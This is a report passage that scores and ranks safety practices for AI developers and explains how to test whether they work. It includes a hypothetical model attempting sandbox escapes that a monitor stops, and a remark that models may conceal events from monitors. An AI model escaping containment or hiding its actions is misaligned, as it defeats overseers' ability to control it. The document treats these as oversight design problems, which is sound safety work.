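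### Snorre Alpha

On November 28, 2004, gas escaped from a well on the seabed beneath Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. The gas could have caught fire and destroyed the platform. World Oil (2008) reports that the crew shut down production and cut the main power, and most of them left by helicopter. About 35 people stayed and restored the power, in violation of several safety regulations. They pumped heavy drilling mud into the well until the gas stopped, and everyone survived.

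A year before the blowout, the platform's staff had taken a safety-culture survey, with favorable results. Stian Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares this survey with two investigations of the blowout. The investigators described a very different workplace. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority found serious failures throughout the planning and execution of the well work, including poor risk assessment and disregard for procedures.

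The survey may have been accurate about the people who answered it. Engineers on shore usually plan work on a well, so a survey of the platform's staff could have missed some of those who made the early mistakes. Conditions could also have changed in a year. But people who are used to breaking a procedure may no longer notice it, and anonymity would not make their answers more accurate.

One platform can't show how often surveys fail. Even a survey with some predictive value would give good scores to many sites that later have accidents, like the 22 sites in the example above. It would be a mistake to treat a good score as proof of safety and cancel an inspection because of it.

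### Do programs to improve culture prevent harm?

Most of the evidence on prevention comes from hospitals, because many have run programs to improve their safety culture and measured the results. Weaver and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of these programs in 2013. They concluded that the programs can improve safety culture and might reduce harm to patients, but that the evidence was generally weak, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *3 interventions to improve patient safety culture*.

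The evidence that culture improves is much better than the evidence that harm falls. *Interventions to Increase Patient Safety in Long-Term Care Facilities* reports that 16 of 20 studies of team training found significantly better attitudes to safety, as did six of eight studies of broader safety programs. A few studies also found better care or fewer errors. Another review from the same period, *Strategies for improving patient safety culture in hospitals* (Morello, Lowthian and Barker, 2013), found only limited evidence, and only for two strategies.

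In "walk rounds", senior managers visit wards and ask staff about dangers. *A checklist for patient safety rounds at the care pathway level* cites eight studies of the practice, including one randomized trial. All eight found improvements in some parts of safety culture or in how staff saw their workplace, but none reported lower risks or better results for patients.

Staff who have just completed a safety course know which answers the hospital wants, so their scores could rise even if they treated patients exactly as before. The hospitals also did much more than survey their staff. If team training prevents errors, a hospital could get that benefit without a survey. To measure what a survey adds, researchers would have to give some hospitals their results, withhold them from others, and compare the harm to patients in the two groups.

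Acting on the results can also go wrong. Norway's national rail administration assessed its safety culture in 2010 and put significant effort into fixing the problems it found. Rolfsen's *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* reports that a 2011 follow-up found that the fixes had organizational weaknesses similar to those they were meant to correct. An AI company that habitually rushes its work could likewise rush the training it introduces after a poor survey result. Rolfsen also found differences between the questionnaires and interviews with staff, and argued that questionnaires alone were not enough.

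### What 50 answers can show

Suppose 50 randomly chosen employees answer a survey question and 80% answer favorably. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 69% to 91%. If another 50 employees answer a year later and the figure falls to 70%, the board can't be sure that anything has changed, because the margin for the difference between the two surveys is about 17 points. With 500 answers, the margin for a single survey would shrink to 3.5 points.

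Inviting all technical staff eliminates sampling error only if everyone replies. In the nuclear survey, just under half of those invited did. If 50 members of a 100-person department reply and 40 of them answer favorably, the share of the whole department with favorable views could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on what the others think. Some people may not reply because they are afraid, so the board should treat a low response rate as a warning itself.

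A large survey can miss a problem that only a few people know about. Suppose a developer has 1,200 technical staff, and the six who maintain its monitoring system know that the system is failing. If all six change their answers from favorable to unfavorable, the developer's overall share of favorable answers falls by half a percentage point. The board wouldn't see a separate result for the six, because the developer combines groups of fewer than ten to protect anonymity.

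An open question, such as "What is the most likely cause of a serious accident here?", would give those six people a chance to explain. But colleagues may recognize a person's writing style, and AI companies have excellent tools for comparing texts, so the outside firm should summarize the comments in its own words.

### What happens when scores matter

A company that publishes its survey scores, or bases bonuses on them, gives employees a reason to answer dishonestly. Suppose 60% of employees have a favorable view of safety at their company. If half of the others pretend to agree in order to protect their managers or the value of their shares, the reported score will rise to 80% even though no one's view has changed.

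Little research seems to have measured this effect directly. The closest evidence concerns injury reports. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of American workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear being disciplined or losing rewards. A bonus for a month without injuries can discourage people from reporting them, and a bonus for good survey results would probably have a similar effect.

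Keeping the results confidential also has a drawback, since a board can ignore bad news it receives in private. A company could reduce this problem by publishing the questions, the response rate and the changes the board made, but not the scores. Regulators could ask to see the full results without ranking companies by them.

### Surveys of AI company staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take a survey. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how they expect a concern to be evaluated and which channels they could use. The main part takes five minutes. All questions are optional, and employees don't have to say which company they work for.

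AIWI promises not to compare or rank companies, which gives employees less reason to make their own company look good or bad. It plans to publish a report, but its survey page has no results.

Anonymity encourages honest answers but makes it harder to know who is answering. AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the survey. It says it collects no metadata, but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion", which could worry a cautious employee. People who are already concerned about safety are probably more likely to answer a survey from a whistleblower group, so the results could show which obstacles employees face, but not what percentage of a company's staff face them.

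No frontier AI developer seems to have published results from a survey of its employees about safety culture. Anthropic's February risk report drew on a small staff survey, but that survey covered AI's ability to automate research, not whether employees felt free to object.

OpenAI fired three safety employees in autumn 2026. An anonymous survey by an independent firm could estimate how many employees are now afraid to speak up, especially if the firm had run the same survey before the firings.

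The EU Code asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs it describes include leaders who set a good example, staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and the results of a staff survey. The survey covers whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know the reporting channels, and are familiar with the company's safety framework. A company could improve the last two results by sending everyone a short course. Whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns is harder to change and more important, so the board should look at that answer separately.

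### The ratings

These ratings are judgments about a confidential survey that goes to the board.

| Scale | Score |
|---|---|
| Cost | 4 (3–5) |
| Reversibility | 5 (3–5) |
| Mechanism | 2 (1–3) |
| Evidence | 2 (1–3) |

**Cost.** If 1,200 employees each spend 20 minutes on the survey and an hour discussing the results, the survey would take 1,600 hours, or about 0.8 of a full-time post. The outside firm and the board might add half a post. Two follow-up projects, each occupying three people for a month, would add another half, bringing the total to just under two posts. A company that skipped the discussions and the projects could score 5, but it would learn less and change nothing. If the results led to a new monitoring team, a 3 would be fairer.

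**Reversibility.** The company buys one survey at a time, and the chair decides each year whether to continue. Signatories of the EU Code can also drop the survey, because the Code mentions surveys only as an example. Cancelling a survey after a bad result would look suspicious, which could support a score of 4. A large Californian developer that included the survey in its published framework would score 3, since it would have to publicly justify dropping it.

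**Mechanism.** A survey can prevent an accident only if employees know about a danger, answer honestly and give the board enough detail to act on, and the board then makes the company fix the problem. OpenAI's executives dismissed an email from two employees with a specific warning about monitoring, and a low survey score is much vaguer, which could justify a rating of 1. The rating is 2 because the results would go to directors rather than executives, and because hundreds of similar answers are harder to dismiss than two people's opinions. A rater who trusts the directors to investigate could give a 3. Publishing the survey scores or rewarding managers for them would make a 1 more likely, because employees would have more reason to hide what they know.

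**Evidence.** Survey results somewhat predict injuries and reactor shutdowns, but this scale measures whether a practice reduces accidents. Most hospital studies found better attitudes, and a few found less harm, after programs that included much more than a survey. A rater who counts team training as part of the practice could give a 3, while one who wants evidence for the survey alone would give a 1.

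## Combining the scores and testing the ranking

A safety-culture survey needs just under two full-time staff and an oversight board needs about seven, but which is the better choice depends on all four scores combined. The table gives the best guess for each score, with the range in brackets. On every score, 5 is the most favorable, and every rating is a judgment. A company could adopt the first five practices by itself, but the investigation board would need an act of Congress.

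| Practice | Cost | Reversibility | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-culture survey | 4 (3–5) | 5 (3–5) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) |
| Near-miss reporting | 3 (2–4) | 4 (3–5) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) |
| Three lines of defense | 2 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) |
| Oversight board | 2 (1–3) | 3 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) |
| Safety cases | 2 (1–3) | 3 (2–4) | 2 (1–3) | 1 (1–2) |
| Investigation board | 3 (2–4) | 1 (1–2) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (1–2) |

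### Dominance

One practice dominates another if it is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one. Anyone who accepts the scores has to prefer the dominant practice, however they weight the scales.

On the best-guess scores, the survey dominates near-miss reporting, which dominates the three lines of defense and the oversight board. Those two have identical scores, and both dominate safety cases. Only the investigation board is outside this chain, because it has the best mechanism score and the worst reversibility score.

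A risk office should be suspicious of this result, because hardly anyone would expect a questionnaire to do more than a board with a veto to stop a dangerous release. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual on choosing between options that differ in several ways, recommends asking whether a dominated option has some advantage that the criteria don't include. Here the missing advantage is the size of the benefit. The scales measure how likely a practice is to help and how serious a mistake would be, but not how many accidents the practice would prevent if it worked.

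### Four sets of weights

A weighted sum multiplies each score by the importance of its scale and adds the results. The four sets below give the weights in the order cost, reversibility, mechanism, evidence:

- **Equal:** 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25
- **Evidence-heavy:** 0.15, 0.15, 0.2, 0.5
- **Mechanism-heavy:** 0.15, 0.15, 0.5, 0.2
- **Cost-heavy:** 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1

For example, near-miss reporting under the evidence-heavy weights gets 0.15 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.45. The brackets show the sums with every score at the low end of its range and with every score at the high end.

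| Practice | Equal | Evidence-heavy | Mechanism-heavy | Cost-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 3.25 (2.00–4.00) | 2.75 (1.60–3.60) | 2.75 (1.60–3.60) | 3.70 (2.40–4.40) |
| Near-miss reporting | 2.75 (1.75–3.75) | 2.45 (1.45–3.45) | 2.45 (1.45–3.45) | 3.00 (2.00–4.00) |
| Investigation board | 2.25 (1.50–2.75) | 2.20 (1.35–2.50) | 2.50 (1.65–2.80) | 2.30 (1.60–3.00) |
| Three lines of defense | 2.25 (1.50–3.00) | 2.15 (1.30–3.00) | 2.15 (1.30–3.00) | 2.30 (1.70–3.00) |
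| Oversight board | 2.25 (1.00–3.00) | 2.15 (1.00–3.00) | 2.15 (1.00–3.00) | 2.30 (1.00–3.00) |
| Safety cases | 2.00 (1.25–3.00) | 1.65 (1.15–2.65) | 1.95 (1.15–2.95) | 2.20 (1.30–3.20) |

The top of the ranking is fairly stable. Combining four sets of weights with three sets of scores (low, best guess and high) gives twelve rankings. The survey beats near-miss reporting in all twelve and comes first in eleven. In the other, which uses the mechanism-heavy weights and the low scores, the investigation board comes first by 0.05. Near-miss reporting comes second in ten rankings and third in two, both with the mechanism-heavy weights.

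The bottom of the ranking is much less stable. Safety cases come last in every ranking that uses the best guesses, but the oversight board comes last at the low ends, and the investigation board comes last or ties for last at the high ends. Finishing sixth rather than fourth is therefore not a good reason to reject one of these practices.

These tests move every practice to the same end of its range, so they miss some ways the ranking could change. If a company wrote its survey into its published safety framework, and the results led it to set up a new monitoring team, the survey would score only 3 for both cost and reversibility. Its equal-weight sum would be 2.50, below near-miss reporting. In theory, even safety cases at their best (3.00) could outrank the survey at its worst (2.00).

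That reversal is less likely than the overlap suggests, because the errors are related. For four of the practices, the mechanism score depends largely on how the rater interprets one event, in which OpenAI's executives dismissed a warning about monitoring. A rater who judges that event harshly would probably lower all four scores together, which would leave their order unchanged.

### Why the survey comes first

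The survey, near-miss reporting, the three lines and the oversight board all score 2 for mechanism and 2 for evidence. Their order therefore depends entirely on cost and reversibility, even under the evidence-heavy weights. The survey ranks first because it is cheap and easy to stop, and the scores are no reason to think it is more likely to work than the other three.

The sums also count nearly the same advantage twice. For all five practices that a company can adopt alone, the reversibility score is one point higher than the cost score. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's research center, warns that two closely related measures can give a single quality double weight. Dropping either scale would leave the order of those five practices unchanged but shrink the survey's lead.

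A regulator who prefers practices that companies can't drop could give reversibility no weight. If the other three scales count equally, the investigation board and the survey tie at 2.67, and moving any weight from cost to mechanism puts the board first.

Regulators can also make near-miss reporting and outside review of safety cases mandatory. Mandatory near-miss reporting has the same four best-guess scores as the investigation board. Both dominate mandatory outside review, which costs more and scores the same on the other three criteria.

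### When a good average hides a useless practice

A practice that scores 5, 5, 1 and 1 is cheap and easy to drop, but a step it depends on has already failed at AI developers, and nobody has measured the practice's effect on accidents. Another practice that scores 2, 2, 4 and 4 is expensive and hard to reverse but probably works. Both average 3, so a company that relied on the average might pick the first because its budget would be easier to approve.

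One remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. It gives the first practice (5 × 5 × 1 × 1)^(1/4), or about 2.2, and the second about 2.8. In a more extreme example from the European Commission handbook, scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and scores of 6, 6, 6 and 6 both add up to 24, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, cite the Human Development Index, which compares living conditions between countries, as an index that switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean.

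The geometric means for the six practices are 2.99 for the survey, 2.63 for near-miss reporting, 2.21 for both the three lines and the oversight board, 2.06 for the investigation board, and 1.86 for safety cases. The investigation board drops from a tie for third place to fifth because it scored 1 for reversibility. But a regulator may want a board that companies can't abolish, so the method penalizes the board for what may be a strength. The results also depend on where the scale starts. If the same anchors ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the investigation board and safety cases would both have a geometric mean of zero.

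A minimum score on mechanism deals with the problem more directly. Under *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, officials reject any option that fails a critical requirement, whatever its other merits. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a similar rule to grade disclosure arrangements for AI. An arrangement without a legal duty to disclose gets a C, the lowest grade, however much guidance or supervision it includes.

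A minimum score of 2 would rule out the cheap, useless practice in the example. All six real practices would pass on their best-guess scores, but only the investigation board would pass at the low end of its range. A minimum of 3 would leave only the investigation board, which a company can't adopt by itself. The sensible minimum for a company is therefore 2, provided it treats any practice it adopts as a trial.

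Another option is to give each practice two scores instead of a single total. The grid below plots likely benefit (the average of the mechanism and evidence scores) against the downside of being wrong (6 minus the average of the cost and reversibility scores). Good choices are toward the top left.

| Likely benefit | Cost of being wrong: 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2.5** | | | | Investigation board |
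| **2.0** | Survey | Near-miss reporting | Three lines, oversight board | |
| **1.5** | | | Safety cases | |

The practices vary widely along the horizontal axis but little along the vertical axis. The ratings are therefore much more useful for identifying which mistakes a company could tolerate than for predicting which practices will work.

### Is it legitimate to add the ratings?

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so they rank practices without measuring how far apart they are. On the cost scale, going from 5 to 3 adds a handful of staff, while going from 3 to 1 delays a release by months. A weighted sum counts these as equal steps. If the step from 2 to 3 on the mechanism scale were worth four ordinary steps, the investigation board's equal-weight sum would rise from 2.25 to 3.00, and the board would rank ahead of near-miss reporting.

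The best-known critique of such scoring concerns risk matrices, tables that combine ratings of a hazard's likelihood and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also found that when more likely hazards tend to be less severe, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

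Suppose a matrix counts a probability as high if it is above 50%, and a loss as high if it is above $50 million. One hazard has a 70% chance of costing $5 million, and another has a 40% chance of costing $35 million. Only the first hazard gets a "high" rating, so the matrix ranks it above the second, even though the first has an expected loss of $3.5 million and the second has one of $14 million.

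Compulsory versions of the borrowed practices tend to score higher on mechanism and lower on reversibility. A method that gets the size of those differences wrong could easily rank the weaker version higher. Krisper (2021) discusses 24 problems with risk matrices in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* and recommends replacing the matrices with fully quantitative methods. A company could follow this advice for cost by counting staff posts and days of delay, but for mechanism and evidence, any figure for accidents prevented would be a guess that readers could mistake for a measurement.

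Specialists in multi-criteria decision analysis, the field that the British manual describes, reply that adding scores is legitimate if the scales are built for it. Raters score each option from 0 to 100 according to how strongly they prefer it, so that equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in value. They then choose the weights by comparing "swings", the differences between the worst and best options on each scale.

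The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) explains why the swing matters. If all the cars a family is considering are about equally safe, safety shouldn't decide which one it buys, even if safety is what the family cares about most. The guidance tells officials not to use simple scoring and weighting, the method used for the sums above.

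Swing weights can change which practice ranks first. Suppose raters score the six practices on each scale, giving the best 100, the worst 0 and the others scores in proportion. They judge that the swing from worst to best matters most on mechanism, so they give it a weight of 100, with 50 each for cost and evidence and 25 for reversibility. The investigation board then comes first with 78, followed by the survey with 56, near-miss reporting with 42, the three lines and the oversight board with 28 each, and safety cases with 6. These weights are invented, but a regulator could reasonably choose them. The raters would still have to check the spacing between scores, for example whether near-miss reporting belongs halfway between the survey and safety cases on cost.

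Weighted sums also require that people can judge each scale without knowing the scores on the others. Reversibility fails this test, because the freedom to drop a practice has almost no value unless the practice might turn out to be useless. Ziosi and colleagues add that the suitability of such decision methods for frontier AI remains largely untested.

The objection affects only the investigation board's place in the ranking. The chain from surveys down to safety cases is based on dominance, which uses only the order of the scores, so it stays the same under any renumbering of the scales that keeps that order. Placing the investigation board requires arithmetic on the scores, so its place should be treated as a matter of opinion.

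### The size of the benefit

Suppose a survey has a 40% chance of cutting the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 1%, and a safety case has a 20% chance of cutting it by 20%. The expected reductions are 0.4% for the survey and 4% for the safety case, so the safety case would be worth ten times as much even though it is half as likely to work.

Nobody knows how large each practice's benefit is, so a fifth scale for it would mostly record raters' hopes. Raters can still identify which practices could have a large effect. Reviewers who can block a training run, or a board that can hold a release, could prevent a catastrophe directly, whereas a survey can only prompt someone else to act.

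A high rank also doesn't prove that a practice is worth adopting. *Multi-criteria analysis* notes that the best option on a list can still be worse than doing nothing. Because the six practices mostly score 2 on mechanism and evidence, a company can't rule this out for any of them.

### How the practices depend on each other

Each practice's total score assumes that a company would adopt it alone, but some practices need information or authority that others provide. Near-miss reports and safety cases are the clearest example. In other industries, engineers update a safety case throughout a system's life, and Feakins and colleagues describe the hazard logs these engineers use to track which dangers still need attention. At an AI developer, near-miss reports could supply the entries for such a log.

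Suppose a safety case claims that at most 1% of a model's attempts to leave its sandbox will succeed. In the first month, the company records 2,000 attempts. The model gets out in 60 of them, and the monitor stops it each time before it does any harm. The month would look like a success without near-miss reports, which show reviewers that the sandbox failed in 3% of attempts and that the claim is wrong.

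OpenAI's new monitoring tools could supply many such reports. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff have to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. One of the three parts of OpenAI's safety-case guidelines covers investigating misalignment incidents, so the company already connects the two practices.

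Safety cases can improve near-miss reporting in return. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that collecting information about incidents doesn't reduce risk on its own. Analysts can compare each report with a safety case's list of discoveries that would invalidate the case. In the earlier example, analysts who received 1,000 reports wrongly flagged 5% of the unimportant ones and sent 59 for investigation. If the list helped them cut that rate to 2%, they would send only 29 and still include nine of the ten that mattered.

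This link will be hard to maintain at a large company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* left open when and how developers should update a case after releasing a model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that a constant stream of operating data could overwhelm the people who check it. A company could start by reopening the case only when a report contradicts one of its written assumptions.

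An oversight board depends even more on others. Its five members work one day a week, so they learn about most dangers from someone inside the company. Suppose a developer's models have 100 dangerous flaws over several years, and the model team finds 80 of them. Executives fix 40 and decide not to fix the other 40. The table shows how many flaws remain, assuming that the board forces a repair whenever it learns of a flaw. All the figures are invented.

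| Arrangement | What happens | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Executives fix 40 flaws | 60 |
| Risk function only | It finds ten more flaws, and executives fix five of them | 55 |
| Board only | Executives tell the board about ten of the flaws they left alone | 50 |
| Both | The risk function tells the board about all 40 of those flaws and the ten it found | 10 |

The risk function removes 5 flaws on its own and the board removes 10. Together they remove 50, because each supplies what the other lacks. Real boards would not be this decisive, but they do miss things, as OpenAI's directors did with the launch of ChatGPT.

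Outsiders who work inside a company and report to its board could fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems.

### An order of adoption

A company should start with near-miss reporting and a survey, which together need between seven and eight full-time posts. Near-miss reporting supplies information that most of the other practices need, and the survey can show whether people are afraid to report. If the company can afford only one, it should choose near-miss reporting despite the survey's higher score, because a survey that finds employees are afraid doesn't give them a safer way to report a problem or set a deadline for fixing it.

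The next step is an independent risk function of about eight people, who run their own tests and can appeal to the board of directors. The company can add the four internal auditors once there is something for them to audit. An oversight board should follow once the risk function can brief it. An oversight board set up earlier would cost almost as much but would depend on what executives chose to tell it.

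Safety cases for every major training run and release come last. By then the company would have near-miss data to test their claims, a risk function to supply reviewers, and a board to support a reviewer who blocks a run. It should learn the method sooner, though, and could do so by writing a case for its single most dangerous run while it is hiring the risk function. That would take six people about two months.

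The main objection to this order is that it puts safety cases last, though they are potentially one of the most powerful practices. A company that expects to train a much more dangerous model within months should write a safety case for it immediately, even with poor data and inexperienced reviewers. A company already working toward safety cases, as OpenAI is, has no reason to stop and should add the practices that would make its safety cases harder to ignore.

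A regulator would naturally require near-miss reporting first and then set up an investigation board, because the board can't investigate events it never hears about. The regulator could then mandate outside review of safety cases once enough qualified reviewers exist.

Near-miss reporting is the strongest bet. It stays near the top under every set of weights, a company can stop it within a quarter, and it makes safety cases more useful even if it prevents few accidents by itself. A safety case that only the company's own staff review, at a company with none of the other practices, is the weakest bet. Its best-guess score is the lowest under all four sets of weights, and nobody outside the team that wrote it would have the information to show it was wrong.

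## Testing an adopted practice and deciding whether to keep it

A company that adopts near-miss reporting or any of the other practices still has to find out whether it works there, and it can't do that just by counting accidents. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a practice cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. A single company would have an 82% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe if the practice did nothing, and a 90% chance if it worked. An executive who initially gave the practice a 50% chance of working should raise that to only about 53% after ten years without a catastrophe.

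Smaller incidents are more common, but a single company still has few of them. A drop from ten incidents in the year before it adopts a practice to six in the year after is weak evidence that the practice worked. If the underlying rate stayed the same, six or fewer of the 16 incidents would still fall in the second year about 23% of the time. Near-miss reporting can also raise the count when it works, because people report incidents they used to keep quiet about.

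### What to measure instead

A company can learn more from things that happen many times a year: how many decisions a practice changes, how many faults it finds and how long engineers take to fix them. To count changed decisions, someone has to write down the plan for a training run or release before the review begins, then compare it with what the company does.

Repair times can mislead if the company leaves out unfinished repairs. If engineers fix five faults in ten days each and another five are still open after 100 days, the average for the finished repairs is only ten days. The company should count a repair as finished when someone has tested it, not when an engineer marks it as done.

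Reviewers who never change a decision may be approving everything without thought, or they may be reviewing excellent work. To tell which, the company has to know how many faults the work contained.

### Planting flaws in a safety case

A company can test whether its reviewers catch faults in safety cases by planting some. It copies four safety cases from finished training runs, and someone outside the review team adds five flaws to each copy, such as a missing network connection or a test result from an older model. Reviewers who haven't seen the originals then examine the copies. Because the runs are already over, a mistaken approval can't allow a dangerous run to go ahead.

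If the reviewers find 12 of the 20 flaws, their detection rate is 60%. With so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%. This estimate is precise enough to show that reviewers miss many flaws, but not to show whether training them helps. If they find 15 of 20 next time, the improvement could easily be luck. For an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 75%, the company would need about 150 flaws in each round.

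Which kinds of flaws reviewers miss may matter more than how many they miss. Suppose ten of the flaws were errors in the evidence and ten were hazards that the case never mentioned. Reviewers who found all ten errors but only two of the missing hazards would also score 60%, yet they would miss most mistakes of the kind that destroyed the Nimrod.

The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real flaws reviewers missed. If reviewers with a 60% rate find six real flaws in a new case, the case probably had about ten, so about four are left. The ends of the interval give a range of about two to nine. This works only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones. The planted flaws may be easier, since the person who planted them could only use flaws that somebody at the company had thought of. Reviewers may also try harder in a test. The company should count false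 alarms too, because reviewers could find every planted flaw by objecting to everything.

To test peer review, researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of only 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers of a safety case can question its authors and ask for more tests, so they should do better, but a company shouldn't assume that they do. Training reviewers may not help much, since attempts to improve peer review have had mixed results, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*.

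### Estimating the near misses nobody reported

A company can estimate how many near misses it overlooks by comparing two sources. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, they mark some fish, release them and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose that over three months, automated monitoring finds 40 near misses and staff report 25, with ten events in both groups. Staff therefore reported ten of the monitor's 40 events, or a quarter. If they also reported a quarter of all the other events, their 25 reports imply a total of 100:

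total = (found by monitoring × reported by staff) / found by both = (40 × 25) / 10 = 100

The two sources found 55 different events between them, so about 45 others went unnoticed or unreported. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used the same method to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records. With only ten matches, the true number of near misses could plausibly be from about 70 to 150, so staff may have reported between a sixth and a third of them.

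The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that staff are equally likely to report an event whether or not the monitor caught it. This will often be false. If employees report events because they saw the monitor's alerts, the extra matches will make the estimate too low. For example, if alerts prompted five of the ten matching reports, staff would have reported only 20 events without them, with five matches. The estimate would then be (40 × 20) / 5 = 160 events, of which staff would have reported only an eighth without alerts.

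The estimate can also be too high if employees don't report events that they assume the monitor has caught, because there are then too few matches. At an AI developer, the estimate is probably more often too low, because obvious events are easy for both people and monitors to notice. Both may also have no chance of finding an event that a model has concealed well, so 100 is better read as a minimum.

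A company with only two sources can't prove that they are independent of each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. For a developer, the third could be a random sample of logs that engineers read in full. Each staff report should also record whether its author had already seen an alert.

Anonymous incident reports can be hard to match with other records. Dutch researchers invited 21 hospitals to join a study comparing harm recorded in patients' files with the hospitals' incident reports, and 14 took part. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* lists anonymous reporting systems among the reasons that others declined. A developer can avoid this problem by removing the employee's name from a report but keeping the time of the event and the number of the training run.

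### Staggering the start

Neither of these tests shows whether a practice caused an improvement. To find that out, the company needs to compare teams that have the practice with teams that don't. Suppose it has eight teams and wants to know whether near-miss reporting speeds up repairs. It introduces the practice to two teams each month, in random order, so after two months four teams have it and four don't. It then stages the same harmless fault in all eight teams, such as a switched-off monitor on a test system, and times how long each team takes to notice and repair it.

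| Average repair time | Before anyone starts | After two months | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four early teams | 18 days | 12 days | 6 days |
| Four late teams | 21 days | 20 days | 1 day |

The late teams improved by a day without the practice, perhaps because of a new tool that everyone received. The best estimate of the practice's effect is therefore five days rather than six. Comparing only the final times would have given eight days, because the early teams were faster to begin with.

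Choosing the early teams by lot matters because teams that volunteer are usually the most enthusiastic. It also makes it easy to check whether the result could be luck. There are 70 ways to choose four teams out of eight, so if the practice did nothing, the four teams that improved most would all be in the early group only once in 70 draws. With four teams, two of them early, the equivalent result would happen once in six draws, so a small company can't learn much this way.

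Researchers tested the surgical checklist in two Norwegian hospitals using a stepped wedge design, in which five surgical specialties adopted it one after another in random order. The study covered 4,475 procedures. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* explains that nurses recorded whether teams used the checklist and that patient outcomes came from hospital databases, so surgeons didn't assess their own work. Complications, including pneumonia, bleeding and unplanned returns to the operating room, fell significantly.

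The trial had flaws that a developer could easily repeat. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reports that the patients treated with and without the checklist differed in specialty and type of anesthesia. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the procedures in the checklist phase because teams hadn't complied with it, and they didn't find out why. If a developer excluded every training run whose team had skipped the safety case, it would probably exclude the most rushed runs and make the practice look better than it was.

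Whole teams should start a new practice together, because people can't easily drop a habit once they have learned it. In a trial at an Indian hospital, researchers randomly chose which of 700 patients would get the checklist. The staff knew who was getting it, so they may have been more careful with the other patients too, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

This design suits near-miss reporting, surveys and safety cases. A company can't give its only oversight board to half of its teams, though the board could take on one family of models at a time. A regulator could stagger a new duty across companies, but it would have to do so before the duty applied to everyone. When researchers in Norway tested a second surgical checklist, the WHO checklist was already mandatory there, so they could measure only what the second one added.

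### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before a practice starts, the company should write down a review date, the results that would lead it to change or end the practice, and the name of someone with the authority to drop it. Otherwise, a useless practice may survive as safety clutter, while executives can find a reason to end one they find inconvenient. Someone outside the project, such as a director, should keep a copy so that nobody can change the criteria after seeing the results.

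For safety-case reviews, the company might set the review for six months after the start and use these rules:

- **Keep the reviews** if reviewers find at least 14 of 20 planted flaws and most of the serious real flaws they find lead to a repair before the run continues.
- **Change the reviewers or the method** if they find between eight and 13, or if executives usually approve runs without the repairs. Then test again within three months.
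- **End the reviews in their present form** if reviewers find fewer than eight in two tests in a row.

Reviewers who really catch 60% of flaws would find fewer than eight in a single test only about 2% of the time. Reviewers who catch just 30% would find eight or more about 23% of the time. A developer following these rules will therefore seldom drop a good practice, but may keep a bad one for another few months.

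Ending a review doesn't make the training run any safer, so the company would need another safeguard or have to stop the run. A company that signed the EU Code would still have to justify its risks in writing.

If nobody is sure whether an established practice helps, the company can withdraw it gradually. *Application of a novel disinvestment research design* describes a hospital trial that began in 2014 and tested whether patients did about as well without weekend services such as physiotherapy. Each month, the researchers withdrew the services from one more ward and checked patients' safety, and they had rules for stopping the trial. A developer could withdraw a form or a meeting in the same way, but shouldn't experiment with removing the only barrier between a dangerous model and the internet.

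### Signs of paper compliance

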